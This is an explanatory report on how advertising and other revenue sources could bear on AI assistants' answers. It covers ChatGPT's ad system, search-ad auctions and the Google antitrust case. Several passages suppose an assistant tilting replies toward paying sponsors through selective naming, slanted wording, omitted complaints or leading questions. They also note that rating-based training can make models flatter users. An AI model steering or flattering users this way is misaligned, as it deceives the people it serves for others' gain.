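# Commercial incentives behind AI answers: advertising, sponsored recommendations and accuracy

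## What AI assistants earn money from, and how that can bear on their answers

AI assistants are products that reply to users in conversation, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are among the best known. People now ask them questions they once settled by comparing several web pages, including what to buy. The firms behind the assistants sell subscriptions and charge businesses for use, and since February 2026 OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT. Advertisers pay to influence what people choose. How much that aim conflicts with users' interest in getting the answer that suits them depends on what the firm is paid for and how the assistant produces its replies.

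Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two suitcases to buy, a hard one at $180 or a soft one at $120. Money could enter the exchange in five places:

- An ad can stand beside the reply. A luggage shop pays for a labelled box under the answer, and the answer itself stays as it was.
- Payment can decide which products the reply names. The user asked about two suitcases, and the assistant brings up a third because its maker has paid.
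- Payment can change how the reply describes them. The same shell is "light" in one version and "thin" in another, and neither word is false.
- Payment can determine what the reply leaves out, for instance that buyers often complain about the wheels of the $180 case. The user has little chance of noticing, since every sentence that remains may be true.
- Payment can shape what the assistant asks before it answers. "How important is a ten-year guarantee to you?" sounds like help with the decision. If only one of the two makers offers such a guarantee, the question has already tilted the choice.

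In the first American tests of ads in ChatGPT, a short message with an image and a link appeared at the bottom of the chat, separate from the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence on the answer. Formats under discussion would let advertisers shape the conversation itself. OpenAI has a partnership with Smartly, an advertising technology firm that already runs ads on Meta's platforms in which a click opens a separate window and a shopping agent recommends products in conversation. Smartly's chief executive thinks OpenAI could eventually adopt something similar, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*. The advertiser would then have paid for which products the agent names, how it describes them, what it leaves out and what it asks, though the user would have clicked on an ad to open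 the window.

### How an assistant produces a reply

An AI assistant writes its replies with a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Users compare replies or mark them good or bad, and developers use these ratings to train the model further, making the kinds of replies users liked more likely. The ratings reflect what pleased users at the time, so a user may approve of a suitcase recommendation without yet knowing whether the suitcase will last.

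Before the conversation starts, the operator (the firm that runs the product) usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of written instructions about the assistant's role, tone and limits. The user normally does not see it. An operator could add a single sentence telling the assistant to mention a certain brand whenever luggage comes up.

Prices and reviews change after training, so many assistants also rely on retrieval. Software fetches web pages or product listings that match the question and adds them to the text the model uses to write its reply. A product missing from these sources is unlikely to appear in the answer, and a seller who controls one of them can influence how the answer describes the product.

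Commercial influence could work through any of these steps, and some would be much easier to check than others. An employee or auditor can read a system prompt, and retrieval leaves a list of pages. The effects of training are stored in billions of numbers inside the model, and an outsider can detect them only by testing many replies.

### What each source of revenue rewards

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue for the company: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. Commission on sales is another possible source.

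A subscriber pays the same fee however much they use the assistant, so the company benefits from renewals, while heavy use only adds to its costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a subscriber who used a $200 plan to the full could cost OpenAI $14,000, as reported in TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026). The ideal subscriber for the company therefore renews every month and asks little. Good advice encourages renewal, and so does an assistant that is pleasant to talk to.

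Developers and many business customers pay by the token, so revenue rises with use. On its own, this would reward long-winded replies, but these customers see the bill, and Google has advertised that its Gemini 3.6 Flash model uses 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor (Rijo, *Explaining inference cost*, 2026). A business can also test replies against its own records and move to a rival, which few individual shoppers will do. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, depends heavily on such customers. Enterprises accounted for roughly 80% of its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and Rijo found no advertising business in the documents for its stock market listing (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). The business that pays and the person who asks can still have different interests, as when a luggage shop rents a model to answer shoppers' questions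 on its own website.

An AI firm's advertising incentives depend on what advertisers pay for. If they pay per thousand views, the firm has a reason to want more conversations and more room for ads in each. If they pay per click, it has a reason to want users who are still undecided when they reach the ad, because a reply that tells users what to buy and where leaves them little reason to click. Advertisers can also bid for outcomes such as completed purchases, which the seller's website reports back through a small piece of code. OpenAI reported that by the end of August 2026 most ChatGPT campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes, both of which depend on what users do after reading the reply.

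A firm that earns commission gets a share of the price when a user buys through its assistant. At an illustrative rate of 10%, the hard suitcase would earn the firm $18 and the soft one $12, while advice to keep using the old suitcase would earn nothing. If only one of the two sellers paid commission, the gap between the two suitcases would be wider. Users can already buy products inside an assistant. OpenAI introduced this in September 2025 with merchants including Etsy and Walmart, and EMARKETER forecast that American online sales through AI platforms would pass $20 billion in 2026 and $144 billion by 2029.

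### Having an incentive and acting on it

Only evidence about the answers themselves can show whether a firm lets these incentives affect them. A firm that could earn money by naming a sponsor's suitcase may hold back because users would leave, because subscriptions bring in more than the sponsor would, or because its staff think it wrong. But answers can also drift towards what earns money without anyone deciding that they should. If a product team tests two versions of an assistant every month and keeps the one that brings more clicks, it is selecting for replies that produce clicks, even if it believes it is selecting for something else.

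It also matters whether someone outside the firm is paying for influence over the user. If a luggage maker buys a mention, the firm could disclose this with a label. Firms make other choices simply to keep people coming back, such as giving the assistant a warm tone, having it agree with what the user already thinks, or ending each reply with a question. No sponsor pays for these choices, so there is nobody to name on a label. Training on user ratings can also lead a model to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. A firm that sells only subscriptions still has an incentive to keep users coming back, because it needs renewals. Advertising adds to that incentive, since every return visit is another chance to show an ad.

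### The sums involved

The journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's 2025 accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, after the Financial Times had verified them. Revenue was $13.07 billion and the operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to TechSpot's summary, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million paid.

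OpenAI spends money on every question from the other 850 million or so users. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that serving free users cost about $4 billion in 2025, or 40% to 50% of what OpenAI spent on computing to run its models. They also called free use OpenAI's main way of advertising its own products, and inferred that the company books part of the cost as marketing. That would help explain why its sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025.

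OpenAI says it sells ads to support this free and low-cost access. It shows them only to people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription ($8 a month in the United States), as it explained in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). The reason is plausible, but OpenAI would still have made an operating loss of about $17 billion in 2025 if ads had paid for every free user. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion that year, more than the company's whole revenue. The pressure to earn more from ads may therefore continue after they cover the free plan.

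ChatGPT's ads began at $60 per thousand views and fell to $25 within ten weeks, Stan reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (2026); CPM means cost per thousand views. Covering $4 billion in costs with ads shown to 850 million people would require a little under $5 per person per year. That would take about 80 views per person a year at $60 per thousand, or about 190 at $25, roughly one every two days. This estimate is rough because it compares 2025 costs with 2026 prices and assumes that advertisers pay the same for a user in any country. After such a fall in price, OpenAI must show more than twice as many ads to earn the same money, or sell something that advertisers value more than a view.

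The cost of a reply varies far more than the price of an ad. Rijo worked out the cost of a 500-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt at the list prices of October 2026. It came to 0.045 cents on Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model and about 0.9 cents on Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon first generated 10,000 tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, the cost rose to roughly 11 cents. One ad view at 2.5 cents would pay for about 55 answers from the small model, fewer than three plain answers from the large one, or less than a quarter of an answer with reasoning. List prices differ from a firm's own costs, but gaps this large give any firm a reason to serve its free users with cheaper models. A cheaper model may give a worse answer about the suitcases even when no sponsor is involved. On October 9, 2026, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite and kept the more expensive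 Flash and Pro models for paying users.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter, although the two firms count sales through partners differently. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, people familiar with its finances said in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

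AI firms often quote an annualised run rate, which extends the revenue of a recent period to twelve months. A month with $83 million of sales gives a run rate of about $1 billion, even if sales in other months are lower. OpenAI's overall run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Advertising was growing much faster. Its run rate was $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and OpenAI announced on August 31 that it had reached $1 billion. In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according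 to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak, since Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

Even at that peak, advertising made up about 6% of OpenAI's overall run rate, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that most revenue now came from enterprise sales, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). If answers tilted toward advertisers drove away even a modest share of paying customers, OpenAI could lose more than advertisers currently pay it. That balance would change if advertising grew to the $100 billion OpenAI projects by 2030, which Stan reported and which is more than thirty times the pace reached after Cyber Monday. Sums of that order are possible, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose advertising business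 grew up around Google's search engine, reported $264.6 billion of advertising revenue in its annual filing for 2024.

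## How search advertising works and what it did to search results

Search engines have sold ads next to their results since the 1990s. In 2024, Alphabet earned about $198 billion in advertising revenue from Google Search and a few smaller services that it reports in the same category. Economists, regulators and a federal court have examined how search advertising affected prices, ad labels and the results.

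### How a search engine sells a keyword

When someone types "hard suitcase" into Google, luggage shops have already chosen the keywords they want to appear under and set the most they would pay for a click. Google looks for shops whose keywords fit the query. A shop that chose "hard suitcase" may let Google show its ad for related searches such as "cabin luggage", and even the "exact match" setting covers other wordings with the same meaning. A bid stays in force until the shop changes it, so every search sets off a new auction, as Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explained in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2006).

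Google gives each ad a quality score. At first this was the predicted click rate, the share of viewers likely to click, but Google later added other factors such as the ad's relevance to the query. Google multiplies each bid by the ad's quality score to rank the ads. An advertiser that wins a position pays the lowest price per click that would have kept its ad above the next one.

Here is the sale with three shops and room for two ads:

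| Shop | Highest bid per click | Quality | Score (bid × quality) | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | $2.00 |
| A | $4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 | $2.00 |
| C | $2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | none | none |

With a quality of 0.10, B needs $2.00 a click to match A's score of 0.20 (0.20/0.10). With a quality of 0.05, A also needs $2.00 to match C's score of 0.10 (0.10/0.05). A bid a dollar more than B and still came second, and it would have to bid more than $6 to overtake B.

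This ranking can benefit both the search engine and the user. If quality equals the click rate and the page has room for only one ad, B brings in an average of 20 cents per view (0.10 × $2.00). Under Yahoo's rule at the time, which ranked ads by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $3 per click. That would have brought in only 15 cents per view, because half as many people would have clicked. Users also see fewer ads that do not interest them. But a high click rate does not prove that the suitcase is good, since a shop can also attract clicks with a misleading headline.

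The engine then shows the winning ads with a label such as "Sponsored". It charges a shop only if the user clicks. A separate system ranks the unpaid results. Before its 2004 stock market listing, Google told investors that it accepted no payment for them.

### Why the winner pays the runner-up's price

Websites sold most early online advertising for a flat fee per thousand views. In 1997 GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began to sell search ads by the click, and each advertiser paid exactly what it had bid. Edelman and colleagues showed why this system was unstable. In their example, a click is worth $10 to one advertiser, $4 to another and $2 to a third, and the page has two positions. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a place, so the $10 advertiser can take first place by bidding $2.02. The $4 advertiser then bids $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each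 other until the top position is no longer worth the price to the $4 advertiser. It drops back to $2.01, and the bidding starts again. Advertisers bought software to change their bids faster than their rivals could. If only the $10 advertiser had such software, the search engine might earn little more than $2 a click, however much the clicks were worth.

Google introduced its version in February 2002. The winner paid only what it took to beat the next advertiser, so it no longer had to keep lowering its bid to just above a rival's. Yahoo soon adopted the same principle. In a second-price auction, a single winner pays roughly the runner-up's bid. Economists call Google's design a generalised second-price auction because it extends that rule to several positions at once.

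When an auction sells several ad positions, an advertiser can sometimes gain more by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 199. If everyone bids the full value of a click, the advertiser that values a click at $10 pays $4 a click for the top position and gains $1,200 an hour. By bidding $3, it would fall to second place, pay $2 a click and gain $1,592. Advertisers therefore have to consider their rivals' bids as well as the value of a click. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, worked out the stable outcomes of such an auction and found that they described the basic pattern of Google's prices "reasonably accurately".

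The quality score also lets the search engine influence prices. If Google raised A's score from 0.20 to 0.28, B would still come first, but its price would rise from $2.00 to $2.80 a click even though nobody had changed a bid. Advertisers on Google could not see their competitors' bids or scores, so B would have had trouble telling whether the increase came from a score change or a rival's higher bid.

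### Brin and Page's warning

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were still at Stanford when they described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* in 1998. In an appendix on "mixed motives", they wrote that they expected search engines that depended on advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which ranked highly because of the links pointing to it. They argued that it would be hard for a search company selling ads to phone companies to justify that result to those companies.

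Brin and Page described several ways advertising could bias search results. An engine could sell places in the results outright, as OpenText had reportedly done. That caused an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. Brin and Page worried more about bias that nobody would notice, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower. They also thought that ads gave an engine a reason to return poor results. A major search engine had failed to return an airline's home page to people who searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, which it would not have needed if the engine had worked better.

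The usual reply is that a search engine has nothing to sell without users, and users can leave. Google's rise supports this. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) credits Google with displacing AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos through a clean page and excellent results, even though Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs against Google in two antitrust cases.

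Google also found a commercial reason to show fewer ads. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), its researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang compared users who had seen more or worse ads for some time with users who had not. Users who had seen bad ads became less likely to click on later ones, so an extra ad could raise revenue at first but reduce it later. Google then halved the number of ads on mobile searches, and the researchers estimated that this would increase its revenue in the long run.

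Users do not always dislike search ads. Sahni and Zhang, in *Are consumers averse to sponsored messages?*, studied an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Those users then searched slightly less than the others. Some had probably found the ads useful, particularly for finding newer businesses that the unpaid results did not yet include. The experiment tested only somewhat more or less advertising, so it cannot show what would happen if a search engine made its unpaid results worse.

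### How the warning has held up

An experiment at eBay, which used to buy ads for searches containing its own name, closely parallels the airline example. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis reported that when eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, unpaid links recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. The engines had been charging eBay for visitors who were already trying to reach its site, though they had not hidden the site, as Brin and Page suspected in the airline's case. A company that stops paying also risks having a competitor's ad appear above its own link.

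Regulators have disagreed about favouritism in the unpaid results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping comparison service prominently while its ranking system pushed rival services down. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page or lower. This resembles the bonus and penalty that Brin and Page described, except that Google favoured its own service rather than a friendly company's. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission had closed an inquiry into similar complaints in 2013 because it thought Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results as improvements for users.

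Google also turned some unpaid space into paid space. Its product search had listed shops' goods for free, but in 2012 it began charging American shops for inclusion and renamed the service Google Shopping. It brought back some free listings in 2020. In 2016 it removed the text ads from the right of its desktop results pages. It also began showing up to four ads above the results for some commercial searches, where the maximum had usually been three, so an unpaid result could move further down the screen even if its rank stayed the same.

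Neither the Commission nor the American court that later ruled against Google found that the company had sold places in its main unpaid results. Brin and Page were right that the pressure from advertising would be strong, but much of the effect appeared around the unpaid results, in the number of ads, their position and how closely they resembled the rest of the page.

### Whether users can tell the ads apart

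Google's early search ads appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links", and the ones above the results had a coloured background. In 2007 the technology writer John Battelle complained about the growing number of ads in Google's results, and his *For What It's Worth* (2007) reprinted the founders' appendix. Google changed the heading to "Ads" in 2010. Over the following years it made the background paler, then replaced it with a small yellow "Ad" badge beside each ad. In 2016 the badge turned green, the same colour as the web address next to it. In January 2020 Google introduced a plain black "Ad" label on desktop pages and put small site icons in the same spot beside unpaid results. Many users complained that they could no longer tell ads from unpaid results, and Google said it would try other arrangements for the icons.

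Later changes made ads easier to spot. In 2022 Google began labeling ads on phones with the word "Sponsored" in bold type on its own line. Since October 2025 it has grouped text ads under one "Sponsored results" heading, which stays on the screen as users scroll past the ads. Users can also collapse the group.

Surveys found widespread confusion even when search ads had coloured backgrounds. Fallows reported in the Pew Internet Project's *Search Engine Users* (2005) that 62% of American searchers did not know that results could be paid or unpaid, and only 18% said they could always tell which were which. These answers were self-reported, and some may have been wrong.

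In *Users' Understanding of Search Engine Advertisements* (2017), the German researcher Dirk Lewandowski tested whether people could tell ads from unpaid results. He showed screenshots of Google pages to 1,000 people chosen to represent Germany's internet users, and asked them to mark the ads or the unpaid results. Only 1.3% marked everything correctly, though a single missed area on any page counted as a failure. Another 9.6% made no wrong marks but missed some areas. On each screenshot taken alone, at most 35% of participants marked everything correctly. In a separate task, people who could not tell ads from results chose ads about twice as often as people who could, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as experience with computers.

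An experiment with different labels gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) showed randomly chosen users search ads labelled "Paid Advertisement". These users clicked on 25% fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The effect was largest among users with little education or online experience. Search engines therefore got some ad clicks under the usual labels from users who would have gone elsewhere if they had understood that the links were ads.

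A search engine that charges advertisers by the click loses money when a clearer ad label discourages users from clicking, and it also decides what the label looks like. Competition gives it little reason to do better if users do not know that they are missing anything.

### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled about 89% of American searches in 2020, and 95% on mobile. In 2021 it paid Apple, phone makers and others $26.3 billion, mostly for default placement. About half of American searches were made in places covered by such contracts.

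Mehta found that Google could raise ad prices without worrying about its competitors. An auction set the price of each click, but Google could adjust the auction's rules. One method, "squashing", raised the runner-up's score so that the winner had to pay more, as in the example where B's price rises from $2.00 to $2.80. Another sometimes swapped two ads with similar scores, which gave advertisers a reason to bid higher to be sure of first place. Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal changes in auction prices. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that some changes had raised prices by about 5%, and perhaps 10% for certain searches.

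Judge Mehta also found that Google faced weak competitive pressure on search quality. He cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This seriously weakens the argument that users would leave a bad search engine, at least for Google in 2020. It does not show that Google made its results worse on purpose. Mehta also wrote that Google had built the best search engine in the industry through good engineering and shrewd decisions.

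Emails from the trial show that Google's search team came under pressure to increase revenue. In early 2019, search revenue was falling short of its targets, and ads executives asked the search team for help. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained that his team was "getting too close to the money". Google denies that it changes unpaid results to increase advertising revenue, and the emails do not prove that it did.

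Users might stay with Google because it is better, they have never tried anything else, or changing a default is a nuisance. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried to separate these reasons in an experiment with American desktop users. Making people choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards. Many people seem to have underestimated Bing before trying it. Most still preferred Google after the two weeks, so its lead was not only a matter of habit.

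### Remedies and appeals

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and its AI assistant Gemini, and ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He also required it to disclose important changes to its ad auctions, so that it could not quietly use them to raise prices. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year.

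Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling and bar Google from sharing its ad revenue with Apple and other distributors, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without such a ban, Google will be free to buy new defaults with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by offering a better product and that such competition can never break antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

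The two sides jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before the trial court about what the existing order requires. Google says the government's proposals go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

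Google also lost a case about the software that places ads on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up that business in an order released in September 2026. Vaheesan considers the remedies in both cases too weak because they let Google keep the means it used to break the law.

### What still protected users

Even a search engine that faced little competition left its users some ways to protect themselves. An advertiser could buy the top position but not the whole page, so someone searching for a hard suitcase still saw several shops and reviews, and could open two of them and notice that they disagreed.

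Users did not make full use of this choice. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched, and secretly reversed the order of Google's results for some of them. These students still tended to click near the top, even when the better pages were further down, though they looked at more results and took longer to decide than students who saw the normal order.

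Separating ads from results also helped, even though the ads were poorly labeled. People who knew what "Sponsored" meant could skip those links, and researchers could count the ads, photograph the labels and test whether people noticed them. Nobody outside Google could examine a small change to the ranking of unpaid results in this way, which is why Brin and Page thought hidden bias was the greater danger.

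Most importantly, search engines linked to pages that other people had written. A luggage maker that paid Google for a click could not change a magazine's complaint about its wheels. Google's ranking affected how easy the complaint was to find, but a reader who found it could read the magazine's own words. An assistant that sums up the same review in a sentence does not show those words by default. Still, linking to the original protected readers only as far as the page itself could be trusted. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024), which followed thousands of product searches for a year, found that most of the highly ranked reviews contained affiliate links, which pay the reviewer a commission when a reader buys.

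## How ads are chosen and shown beside AI answers

A luggage shop that advertises on Google picks the searches it wants to appear under. On ChatGPT, it describes the kind of conversation that would suit its product, and OpenAI's software decides which conversations fit. OpenAI explained how the software does this in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* (2026), an engineering post published on October 21. The journalist Elias Mercer described the main steps the next day in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

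### From the conversation to a few candidate ads

Suppose a shop wants to sell the hard suitcase from the earlier example. It uploads a headline, a short description, an image and the address of the page the ad links to. For each group of ads, it can add a context hint describing the conversations, topics or keywords where the product may be relevant. The shop might write "people comparing cabin suitcases for frequent flights". A hint can be up to 280 characters long, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). OpenAI warns in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that hints only guide the matching and do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

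A user on the free plan now asks ChatGPT which of the two suitcases to buy, and mentions that she flies every month and that the zip on her last case broke. While one system writes the answer, another looks for ads. It first turns the conversation into search queries, such as "durable cabin suitcase", a phrase she never typed. It also turns the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

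Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the conversation becomes (0.6, 0.8), the luggage ad (0.8, 0.6) and an ad for meal kits (−0.8, 0.6). A common way to compare two lists is to multiply their first numbers together, multiply their second numbers together, and add the results. The luggage ad scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and the meal kit ad scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The luggage ad can score well even if it shares no words with the conversation.

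Comparing every conversation with every ad would be slow, so OpenAI uses approximate-neighbour indexes. These organise the ads in advance so that the system searches only the most promising part of the collection. This is much faster but sometimes misses a good match.

A language model then processes the chat and selects candidate ads. OpenAI has post-trained this model, meaning it took a general model and trained it further for a particular job. A model that processes the whole chat can make distinctions that keyword matching would miss. For example, someone asking how to mend a suitcase uses much the same words as someone asking which one to buy, but may not want to see an ad for a new one. That person is also a good prospect for a luggage shop, so whether the model selects the ad depends on what OpenAI trained it to predict.

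### Checks, the auction and the finished ad

The candidate ads go through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Further filters apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's ad policies, remove duplicates, and spread each advertiser's budget over time.

An auction, not the language model, determines which ad appears where and at what price. OpenAI describes it as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. A shop with a lower bid can therefore win if the system rates its ad as more relevant, as in Google's keyword auctions.

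Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI suggests that those paying for clicks start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The price of ChatGPT's early ads had fallen to $25 per thousand views. OpenAI would earn about the same from five to eight clicks per thousand views if advertisers paid their full bids. It would need slightly more clicks in practice, because the winner of a second-price auction usually pays less than its bid.

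The system can still suppress an ad in a final check if the ad seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. ChatGPT does not delay its answer to wait for an ad, so if the ad service is slow or broken, OpenAI loses a sale but the user is not affected.

The ad appears below the reply with the shop's name, logo and image. Above the ad is a one-sentence introduction, which OpenAI calls neutral. A separate model writes this introduction, rather than the advertiser or the model that wrote the answer. Because it directly follows the answer and is written in much the same style, a user may well assume that the assistant that compared the suitcases has also looked at the shop and is now introducing it.

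OpenAI may also have written part of an ad's text. In October 2026 it introduced automated changes to ads, which can rewrite a headline, resize an image, translate the text or change the web address that a click opens. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) noted that not all advertisers are comfortable with that much automated control.

OpenAI designed its ad system to receive information from the conversation but have no part in writing the answer. An ad can therefore contradict the advice above it. For example, if ChatGPT recommends a soft suitcase, a company that makes hard ones may be especially keen to advertise below the answer.

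### What the system uses about a person, and where it shows no ads

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it matched them to the user's current conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If personalisation is on, the system may also use memory, the details about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations. Someone who planned a trip to Japan last month could see a luggage ad today while asking about something else. OpenAI wrote in August that the extent of this personalisation depends on the country and the user's settings. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads, because the system can choose them based on the current chat.

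Advertisers provide information too. They can aim ads at particular places or devices and upload product feeds, which are regularly updated lists of what they sell. They can also use custom audiences, which in online advertising generally are groups that an advertiser defines from its own data, such as a list of past customers.

OpenAI shows no ads to people under 18, whom it identifies by the age on their account or a model's estimate. At launch, its rules also excluded ads from conversations about health, mental health and politics, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI has since described broader guardrails meant to keep ads out of conversations in which the user seems emotionally vulnerable.

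To apply such rules, a person or a model has to classify each conversation by topic. A question about diabetes is clearly about health and a question about a pasta recipe is not, but a request for low-calorie dinners could be classified as either. A weight-loss company such as WeightWatchers, which advertises on ChatGPT, would gladly pay to appear beside that request. A system that excludes too few conversations will show people ads at bad moments, but excluding too many means giving up some of the conversations that advertisers value most.

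Advertisers that qualify can set their own exclusions by entering "negative phrases" for contexts they want to avoid. OpenAI is also developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads appear. These pilots are meant to reassure brands that don't want their ads to appear beside embarrassing content, and they do not test whether an ad was good for the person who saw it.

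### What happens after the click

When a user clicks an ad and reaches the shop's website, two tools can report what she does next. The pixel is code on the page that registers events such as a purchase. The Conversions API lets the shop's own computers send the information to OpenAI. OpenAI introduced both in spring 2026 and said in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that they would help it match ads better without giving advertisers access to individual conversations.

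These reports let OpenAI offer ad campaigns that aim at purchases or sign-ups. Under one option, the system looks for users who are likely to buy, but the shop pays for each click whether or not the user buys anything. OpenAI also learns from the shop's reports which kinds of conversation lead to sales.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described early data from August in which ChatGPT found places for ads and produced clicks at a reasonable rate, but problems appeared once people reached the advertiser's site. A click-based system can appear to work for some time despite such problems, because the firm that sells the clicks gets paid before anyone knows what they were worth.

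*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists more flattering figures, which OpenAI has published from its partners. The measurement firm DV Rockerbox reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its average for paid search. Attribution means crediting a sale to an ad that the buyer saw or clicked on beforehand. It cannot show whether the buyer would have bought anyway, and the same problem arose with eBay's ads for its own name.

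An experiment can better show whether ads changed what people bought. An advertiser runs its ads in some regions but not others, then compares sales. OpenAI is exploring such tests with the firms Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. WorkMagic found that ads for the wellness brand Dose produced a statistically significant increase in purchases, and that 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. This result covers only one brand, chosen for an announcement, and doesn't show whether those people were happy with what they bought.

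### More advertisers and more formats

One placement can hold ads from several advertisers, and OpenAI says it puts the most relevant ad first. A user who sees ads for three luggage shops under an answer can compare them, but she may also mistake them for a shortlist of the best shops, even though all three paid to appear and the best shop may not have bid.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a visual ad format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The ad shows a large image of a product or of someone using it, and in the first American tests it appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate from the picture the user asked for. Users have little else to look at while they wait, so advertisers can buy attention that ordinary replies do not offer.

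A month earlier, OpenAI said in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after they click on an ad. This is the most important change for the content of a conversation, and it is close to what Smartly's chief executive had expected. An ordinary search ad leads to a shop's website, which most people know belongs to the seller. A Sponsored Agent also speaks for the seller, but it answers questions the same way as the assistant the user has just left. The click and the label separate the two, and a user could forget both after ten minutes of conversation.

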